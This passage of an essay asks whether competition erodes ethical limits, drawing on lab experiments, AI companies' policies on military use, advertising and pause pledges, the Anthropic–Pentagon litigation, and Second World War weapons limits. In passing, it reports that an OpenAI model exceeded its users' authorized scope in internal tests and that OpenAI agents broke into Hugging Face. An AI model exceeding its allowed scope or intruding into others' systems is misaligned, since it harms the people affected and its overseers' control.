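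The designs varied widely. In one, participants solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each correct answer. Those in the competitive group also got a 70 pence bonus if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another, participants moved sliders on a screen, and in the competitive group the best of 25 won £10. All participants then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

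Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. A randomly chosen competing participant would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competing one about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behaviour, two gave such evidence that it improved behaviour, and the other 36 gave no clear answer. There was no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

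In 26 of the designs, a participant's moral choice affected the chance of winning. If people give up their principles because doing so helps them win, competition should have done more harm in these designs than in the other 19. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference, although 45 designs may be too few to detect one.

Participants competed briefly with strangers for small sums. None risked losing a business or watched customers leave month after month for a less scrupulous competitor, so the experiments are weak evidence about how firms behave under sustained pressure. But they suggest that competition has little immediate effect on people's morals, which makes the loss of customers a more likely explanation for what happened at the garages.

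### Limits that pay for themselves

Some firms make more money because they keep a self-imposed limit. Davies's *Abstinence from Child Labor and Profit Seeking* models two firms that compete on price for customers who differ in how much they value goods made without child labour. If the firms sold identical goods, each would keep undercutting the other until little profit was left. If one refuses to use child labour, they appeal to different customers and both earn more.

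This would explain why firms that avoid child labour don't support a ban on importing goods made with it, which is the puzzle Davies starts from. After a ban, their restraint would no longer set them apart. Similarly, one lender could attract borrowers who want to know that a person will hear them out, while another attracts those who only want the lowest rate. Neither would gain much from driving the other out. But the hearings would protect only applicants willing to pay for them, and those most likely to be refused may be the least able to pay.

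Customers must also be able to tell whether a firm keeps its limit, which is harder with a chatbot's training than with a loan hearing. If they can't check quality, a company can quietly reduce it and keep the savings.

Non-profit status weakens this temptation because a non-profit can earn a surplus but can't distribute it to owners. If a non-profit lender secretly halved the length of its hearings and saved $50,000, nobody could take the money as a dividend. That gives borrowers a little more reason to believe a promise they can't verify, although the managers might still spend the money on higher salaries or a better office.

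Non-profits still have to compete. Shleifer says that American universities' not-for-profit status severely limits their commercial activities. But he also describes universities turning to commercial sport, commercial research and online courses because they need money to compete for academics and students. A non-profit lender would likewise have to match its rivals' rates and salaries. It would have no shareholders demanding higher profits, but it also couldn't sell shares to pay for expansion.

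Shleifer expects moral pressure to work best on organizations with money to spare, such as Nike, which profits from its brand, or universities with large endowments. But he thinks competition is strong enough that even at the richest private universities, moral pressure can at best delay commercialization. How long money can delay it depends on the size of the financial gap the money has to cover.

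### If AI makes the gaps larger

The firms in these studies had fairly modest disadvantages. In Austria, for example, the gap between men's and women's wages limited the cost of preferring men. If AI made unrestricted firms several times as productive as those with limits, the firms with limits would be at a disadvantage that few firms in the American productivity data have ever faced.

The table applies Syverson's American figures to a typical plant, again assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It also shows how long savings equal to half a year's revenue would last if a firm had to match the prices of an otherwise identical rival that did not have the limit and just broke even.

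| Output lost because of the limit | Extra cost of making the same amount | Productivity rank of a plant that was in the middle | How long the savings last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 42nd percentile | 9.5 years |
| 20% | 25% | 19th percentile | 2 years |
| 50% | 100% | Below the 1st percentile | 6 months |
| 90% | 900% | Far below the 1st percentile | 3 weeks |

A firm with a 5% loss still has many competitors that are less efficient for other reasons, and it has nearly ten years to find savings elsewhere. If the loss is 50%, almost every competitor is more productive, and good management is unlikely to make up the difference. These figures are for the whole firm, and a limit on one small step would usually cause a much smaller loss, unless all the other steps had to wait for it.

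The strength of competition matters as well as the size of the gap. In an industry where the plant at the 90th percentile was five times as productive as the one at the 10th, as in China or India, a median plant that lost half its output would fall only to about the 14th percentile. Firms can evidently survive very large disadvantages in some markets, perhaps because customers can't easily switch or because more efficient firms can't expand.

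Large gaps would probably also change how limits end. In Weber and Zulehner's model, costly preferences stay common because founders don't know what those preferences cost. If everyone could see that human hearings doubled a lender's costs, few people would start lenders that offered them, so few new ones would replace those that closed. The boards of existing lenders would see the same figures, and many would presumably drop their limits long before their savings ran out. Firms could then widely abandon their limits with very few bankruptcies.

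Limits that customers pay for would be more secure, but customers would pay only so much. A borrower who would accept a 5% higher fee in return for a hearing might not pay double. Some borrowers would, and a small lender could survive by serving them.

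## Which limits have AI companies kept, and which have they dropped?

Evidence about discriminating employers and lenient garages can only suggest how AI companies will behave. The companies' own record is short, but it includes several limits they announced and then kept, narrowed or dropped. It leaves out any limits that companies never announced and later gave up.

### Military work at OpenAI and Google

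Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. Biddle (2024) reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* that the company had removed those words. OpenAI kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. It said it wanted clearer rules, and that some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission.

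OpenAI loosened its limit on military use but didn't drop it entirely. It kept a rule about weapons and let armed forces buy its model for most other purposes. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Google still had a stricter pledge when OpenAI changed its policy, so rivals don't seem to have forced the change. A growing company may drop a limit just because it wants the business that the limit rules out.

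In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's software helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it openly removed both promises. In *Responsible AI* (2025), Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

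Google appears to have abandoned its pledge under competitive pressure. The competition it described was between countries, but it also had commercial rivals. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all opened their models to American defence work by the end of 2024. The employees who had won the pledge had also lost influence. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of workers who protested against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

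Neither decision shows that a limit on military use would have shut the company out of the market. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic an agreement the same size as OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's terms still ruled out two military uses.

### Advertising in chat services

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he thought of advertising as a last resort. In January 2026 the company announced it would test ads in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States, to help pay for wider access. It promised that advertisers would not influence the chatbot's answers or see users' conversations.

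Sam Altman had called advertising a last resort but hadn't promised to avoid it, so OpenAI didn't break a limit when it started selling ads. The company still says it doesn't optimize for time spent, but selling ads by the view gives it some reason to weaken that limit.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising, and said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. The promise is less than a year old and has probably cost Anthropic little, because it earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of free users to pay for. Anthropic also used the promise to set itself apart in Super Bowl commercials, much like the firms in Davies's model that profit from refusing to use child labour. The promise would be harder to keep if Anthropic came to depend on a large free audience.

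### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts in one of Anthropic's two cases against the government. In July 2025, Anthropic made a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave other customers. The military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

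Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing a new military platform for Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's refusal to drop its bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare became famous, but it agreed to drop most of its other restrictions before anyone threatened to punish it.

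Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave partly technical reasons for keeping the other two limits. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The company also said that dropping the bans would contradict its values and founding purpose. If reliability is the only obstacle, Anthropic can lift its ban on autonomous warfare once Claude is reliable enough, but better software would not resolve an objection to mass surveillance.

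Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

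Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even non-military business. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although it accepted use for all lawful purposes. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in the OpenAI deal "safety theater".

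In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and a senior official ordered the military to remove its products within 180 days. But the two sides kept negotiating. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and the next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about the contract and said they were "very close".

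#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, including the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The United States was at war with Iran, and the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

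On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked, but said it could not impose sweeping penalties on a company for disagreeing with it in public.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems was a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains the reasoning. The majority thought it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send the military an altered version. Under the law in this case, Hegseth did not have to find that the company meant any harm. The majority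 also attributed the designation to the failure of the contract talks and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but they differ on what the government was reacting to. If Lin is right, a company that refused the same terms quietly might have lost little more than the contract, but in the D.C. Circuit's view the refusal itself was enough to get the company excluded.

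The second possibility would worry many more suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send employees into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued similarly on 13 October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

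The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force.

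#### The case for the Pentagon

Joel Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while reserving "a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war.

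Whether Anthropic had a veto depends on what counts as one. It could not switch Claude off or see how the military used it, so it could not have stopped an operation under way. But Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A commander who honored the contract would then have to wait for a private company's answer. The Pentagon had good reason to dislike that arrangement, but it could have avoided it by choosing another supplier, without stopping its contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

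#### What the limit still covers

On 20 November, a television interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon still used Claude. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said it was not used "for sort of war activities", for the Pentagon's supply chain or for "those things that they refuse to do". His answer does not rule out other uses. Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two refusals in Judge Lin's account.

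The separation was slow and incomplete, perhaps because the government was punishing a supplier whose products it couldn't easily replace. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws.

Anthropic kept its two limits, but they now restrict very little of what the American military does with AI because the Pentagon can take the same tasks to other suppliers. How much protection was lost to this leakage depends on what those suppliers' contracts forbid and whether anyone can enforce them.

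### Growth after the refusal

Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). On 19 November the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion. The shares sold for $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

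These figures rule out one version of the argument for dropping limits, since Anthropic refused its government's demand, suffered an extraordinary punishment, and still grew almost fourteenfold in a year. But the refusal may still have reduced its revenue, because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. If it would have earned $18 billion in the same six months, the dispute cost it $1.7 billion, or more than 9% of that revenue, even though it still grew very fast.

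The lost agreement was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic had received the full $200 million in equal instalments, six months' worth would have been $50 million, about 0.3% of its revenue for the half-year. The larger risk was losing business from customers that also sell to the government. Anthropic told Judge Lin that if all the measures took effect, it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its total revenue for 2026 could fall by several billion dollars. These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had an interest in making them large. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

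Most of that threatened loss hadn't had time to happen, because Lin suspended the broadest measures less than a month after they began. When the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, she answered that the rise reflected her order. Anthropic's growth therefore shows how a company can do when it keeps a limit and a court protects it from most of the punishment.

The quarterly figures don't isolate the cost of the refusal either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Combined with the half-year total, this implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue more than doubled just after the government blacklisted the company, then grew more slowly. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, attributes the slowdown mainly to rivals' models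 becoming relatively better and to customers' complaints about Anthropic's. Changes this large would hide an effect of a few hundred million dollars in either direction. The refusal may also have won Anthropic some customers who admired it.

Anthropic's reported loss is even less useful as a measure of what its principles cost it. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz explains that nearly all of the loss came from an accounting rule, because Anthropic's rising value increased the recorded value of notes it had issued to investors. Its cash flow for the period was positive, at $3.9 billion.

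The share sale is better evidence about investors. They bought shares two months after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. Anthropic had warned them that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors evidently still valued the company highly, though they might have paid more without the dispute.

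### Profit and acting alone in the prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers the risks. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore a rare statement of how a company with self-imposed limits sees its own position, although lawyers help write such documents and tend to include every risk they can think of.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They may therefore give up profit for that purpose, but the duty doesn't specify how much. Anthropic also warns investors that it can't assure them it will achieve the purpose. The Los Angeles Times treats this warning with some scepticism.

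Outside shareholders will find it hard to make Anthropic put profit first. Its seven founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally chooses a majority of the board. This structure should reduce the pressure from investors that Shleifer described, but it doesn't stop the founders from weakening a limit themselves.

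Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. On his reading, Anthropic also makes clear that it won't slow its development alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but the rest of what Amodei has called "pacing the frontier" would have to apply to the whole industry.

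He also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. If he is right, the company is making much the same argument as Critch and Kulveit and colleagues, but about itself. The claim is a prediction by an interested party, but it shows which limits Anthropic thinks it can keep. The company could refuse two military uses and survive losing some customers, but it apparently doesn't believe it could stay in business without using AI in its own research.

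Anthropic's spending plans leave it less room to turn business away. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which also develops AI, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, or 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. With bills this large, a limit that cost a tenth of revenue would be much harder to keep than when the company was small.

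### Pledges about speed

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

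Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because competitors would carry on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would no longer have advanced models to study or much influence over the others. This assumes that competitors would hardly slow down in response, and models of unilateral commitment differ on whether that is true.

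Critics can reply that Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A company gives up nothing by pledging to pause until it actually has to, and if it may rewrite the pledge as that moment approaches, it hasn't committed itself to much. Under the condition that replaced the pledge, Anthropic promises restraint when restraint is easiest, since a developer far ahead of everyone else can stop for a few months and keep its lead. In a close race, where the temptation to cut corners is strongest, the new policy lets Anthropic continue.

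In *Time*, Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, said the change was understandable but worried that, without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's pledge about training had some effect while it lasted, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable safety frameworks within a year of it. But Anthropic later dropped the pledge openly and gave competition as the reason. Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei on the same day does not seem to explain the decision, because the Pentagon was demanding freedom to use Claude, which the pledge did not restrict.

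By contrast, OpenAI in September 2026 shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorized, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models, while OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned from a better one, an amount nobody outside the company knows.

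Several things made this restraint easier than a pause in training. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. It was also in a strong position; Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as struggling against it in the third quarter. Businesses don't want software that exceeds its instructions, so the decision protected OpenAI's reputation as well as the public. OpenAI also had particular reason to be careful because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay, but it is weaker evidence of whether one would do so if the delay helped only other people.

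### Scoring the promises

Two projects have compared many companies at once. One of them, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they were keeping eight voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On the commitment to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

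A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights carefully but doesn't disclose how would get the same score as one that does nothing. Low scores therefore don't prove that companies broke their promises, but they do mean competitors can't easily check whether the others are keeping a limit.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies on a wider range of safety practices for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or slightly lower. The three companies with the best grades were also among the most capable developers, which doesn't support the idea that careful companies fall behind. But the grades don't show that safety helped these companies succeed, because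 their success may have paid for their safety teams.

Neither score measures erosion directly. A company can score well for publishing reports and still have dropped an important limit, as OpenAI and Anthropic both had by the spring of 2026. To detect erosion, somebody would have to compare each promise with its earlier versions.

### The cases side by side

| Limit | Pressure | What rivals did | Outcome | Company's reason | Other explanations |
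|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no military use | Attractive new customers | Google kept a stricter pledge | Dilution, January 2024 | Clearer rules; useful security work | Revenue; ties with government |
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Defence market; rivalry between countries | Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took on defence work | Abandonment, February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI | Employees had lost influence |
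| OpenAI: advertising only as a last resort | Cost of serving free users | Anthropic promised to stay free of advertising | Began advertising in 2026; never a firm limit | Wider access | Need for revenue |
| Anthropic: no advertising in Claude | Weak so far | OpenAI began to sell advertisements | Promise made in February 2026 | Advertising would distort the product | Business customers already pay; good publicity |
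| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Pentagon ultimatum, then blacklisting | OpenAI made a deal within hours | Kept, after Anthropic dropped most other restrictions; government punished it | Claude not reliable enough; company values | Reputation with staff and customers |
| Anthropic: pause training if safeguards aren't ready | Fast-moving competitors | Continued training | Abandonment, February 2026 | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Growing cost of a pause |
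| OpenAI: no release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October | Lost sales | Continued releasing models | Release shelved, September 2026 | Model exceeded its authorized scope | Reputation after the Hugging Face attack; commercial lead |

No company in the table shrank or failed because of a limit, so none of these cases is an example of selection. The leaders who weakened limits chose to do so while business was growing. This fits Shleifer's account, in which owners give in long before they would go bankrupt, although most of these companies were getting richer rather than poorer.

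### Rivals, buyers and politics

Competition did not cause all of these changes. A competitor can take customers from a company that keeps its limits, but it can't forbid them to buy from that company. In the Pentagon dispute, competition explains at most the loss of a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars in 2026, and that larger threat came from the government's use of legal powers that no competitor has.

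Competition still played a part in the dispute, because the Pentagon's power over any one supplier depended on what the others would agree to. Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows why he could do without Claude. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, build its own models or compel a company to supply one.

Whether a company keeps its limits also depends on how much it needs the buyer. Anthropic could refuse because the contract was a tiny part of its revenue. A small company that earned half its income from the Pentagon would have found the same demand much harder to refuse, and might have removed its restrictions while the negotiations were still private.

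Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge is the best evidence that competition between AI companies erodes limits. But Anthropic acted on a prediction about what a pause would do, not on losses it had suffered from pausing. For Google and OpenAI, it is hard to separate the fear of falling behind from the desire for new revenue and the politics of national security.

Companies' own explanations don't settle whether competition made them drop a limit. A company has reason to blame competition even when it faced little, because that sounds better than admitting it wanted the money. One way to check would be to see what the company does once it has a clear lead. If it dropped a pledge because competitors were close behind, it should then be willing to restore it. Anthropic's new policy leaves that possibility open.

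## Do states keep limits that their rivals may ignore?

Anthropic could ask a judge whether the Pentagon had treated it lawfully. When a state breaks a promise about weapons, other states can protest, retaliate or fight, but they have no comparable remedy because no court can make a major power obey.

A state's losses may also be permanent. A lender that keeps its loan officers too long can still buy the software that replaces them next year, but a country that loses a war because it kept a person in charge of every drone may not recover. Governments therefore worry about unlikely dangers that a company's board could reasonably ignore.

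Armies also hide what they build. Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation that kept the two lenders from cheating in the repeated game, and the threat fails completely if a state that cheats can win before anyone finds out.

States have some advantages over firms in keeping limits. A rival can't lure away a country's citizens with lower prices, so in peacetime a state can keep a limit that puts it at a disadvantage for decades without shrinking. It can also stockpile a weapon it has promised not to use first, and threaten to use it if its rival does. Competitive pressure on states comes largely from fear of a future war, so a state is more likely to abandon a limit than to be displaced by rivals for keeping it.

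### Three limits in one war

The Second World War offers an unusually good comparison because the same countries entered it with limits on three kinds of attack. Treaties prohibited submarines from sinking merchant and passenger ships without first ensuring the safety of the people on board, and prohibited the first use of poison gas. Governments also wanted to avoid bombing civilians. They considered all three kinds of attack militarily useful. Yet the limit on submarines broke down within weeks and the limit on bombing within a year, while Britain and Germany never used gas against each other on the battlefield.

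Legro (1994) asked in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* why accidents destroyed some of these limits and not others. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British passenger liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. The submarine's captain had orders to spare such ships. He said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights, but it was not zigzagging, its lights were on, and the evening was clear.

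Britain called the sinking deliberate and responded with defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the treaty. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked for permission to attack merchant ships freely. By October Germany was largely ignoring the limit in its attacks on British shipping. Britain continued to observe the limit against Germany until the following spring.

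Bombing escalated after German aircraft accidentally hit London in August 1940. Britain treated the raid as intentional and bombed Berlin. Some historians think Prime Minister Winston Churchill wanted to provoke Germany into attacking London instead of the Royal Air Force's fighter bases. Legro finds little direct evidence for this, and notes that the fighter force was not yet in its worst trouble when Churchill decided to bomb Berlin.

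There were also several incidents involving gas. Polish troops used mustard gas against German soldiers in 1939, but the German army assumed that Poland's high command hadn't ordered it. The army's chief of staff stopped the German Foreign Ministry from using the incident for propaganda. In 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian harbour of Bari. About 1,000 civilians died in the raid, many of them from the gas, and the Allies tried to cover it up. Also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and released gas that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident.

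#### Four explanations

Legro compared four explanations. One is friction, the general Carl von Clausewitz's term for the confusion and chance of war, which should make escalation most likely when fighting is intense and information is poor. Another is the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe. Under this explanation, states should escalate when striking first brings a large advantage. A third is traditional organization theory, in which armed forces want freedom of action and prefer to attack, so they should push to use whatever they have prepared.

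Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. These beliefs influence which weapons a service trains with and pays for, what its intelligence officers conclude about an accident, and which plans are ready when a political leader asks for options.

Germany's submarine commanders built their training around aggressive attacks on trade, whereas the British navy thought such attacks unimportant. A British submarine let the German liner *Bremen* go despite strong reasons to sink it. The Royal Air Force believed it could break a nation's will by bombing it, and one of its early chiefs claimed the effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1. Gas had no similar support within the military. It slowed the fast attacks that German generals favoured, and British officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with it.

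The table compares the predictions with what happened in the six cases where a limit was at stake. It covers only accidental escalation, so it excludes Germany's later, deliberate bombing of British cities.

| Case | Outcome | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organization theory | Military culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German submarines | Escalation | Restraint | Restraint | Escalation | Escalation |
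| British submarines | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint | Escalation | Restraint |
| British bombing | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint | Escalation | Escalation |
| German bombing | Restraint | Escalation | Restraint | Escalation | Restraint |
| British use of gas | Restraint | Escalation | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint |
| German use of gas | Restraint | Escalation | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint |

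The military-culture explanation fits all six cases, and each of the other explanations fits two. But Legro proposed that explanation and also judged what each service believed and what each theory predicted, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

Fear of retaliation is an obvious alternative explanation for the restraint in using gas. Britain and Germany both had stocks of gas, and each worried about provoking the other. Japan used gas in China, which had little ability to retaliate in kind. By the end of the war, Allied aircraft could have dropped huge amounts of gas on German cities.

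Fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and Germany could also bomb each other's cities and did. British commanders also remained reluctant to use gas after one of their stated reasons no longer applied. In 1942 they ignored Japan's use of gas in China partly because India was vulnerable to a gas attack. In 1944 India was no longer at risk, but they still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas. Fear of retaliation probably restrains states best when the people who would use a weapon don't much want it.

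The submarine case also shows that a limit can fail even when a country gives up very little by keeping it. Germany had only 26 ocean-going submarines, about a third of which could be on patrol at once, and it expected no significant strategic gain from attacking freely at the start. Hitler wanted restraint because he hoped to avoid a war with Britain and America. The limit still broke down because the submarine service, which had to keep it, had trained to attack freely.

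### A treaty with no inspectors, and a ban on blinding

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, then banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally acknowledged the programme in 1992.

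A state can keep a limit and survive a rival's cheating, even when the rule fails to remove the danger. The United States kept its limit on biological weapons for two decades while the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, and it didn't lose the Cold War as a result. It could do this because its nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack and a germ that spreads is hard to aim. But the two countries never fought a war that tested whether the Soviet weapons gave a real advantage, and the treaty did nothing to protect the people of Sverdlovsk.

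In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban is a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). States adopted it before such lasers were widely used, so no army had to give up a weapon it relied on.

The ban is narrow. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if this sometimes blinds someone. They probably lost little by giving up blinding weapons, since they can usually stop a soldier by other means. Violations would also be fairly easy to notice, because many soldiers would have burned retinas.

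Limits on autonomy are harder to check. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack by itself, depending on its software. An inspector wouldn't know what the drone would do later, because the software could be changed after the inspection.

### Technologies that nobody built

A few famous treaties are a small sample, and people may remember them because they are unusual. AI Impacts, a research group, has searched more widely for what it calls resisted technological temptations. In these cases, someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others.

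AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* describes three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), nuclear power, and trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. The group roughly estimates that the value given up is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of this century for geoengineering. For vaccine trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, it estimates a similar sum and between 100,000 and a million lives.

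The restraint had several causes. Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that geoengineering would need. Local campaigns against nuclear plants grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them. Vaccine trials need approval from medical research review boards, which get more blame for allowing harm than for delaying benefits.

These three cases show that people don't always build what is profitable. But none of them is a weapon, and closing nuclear plants doesn't make a country easier to invade. AI Impacts lists weapons only among the plausible cases it hasn't investigated.

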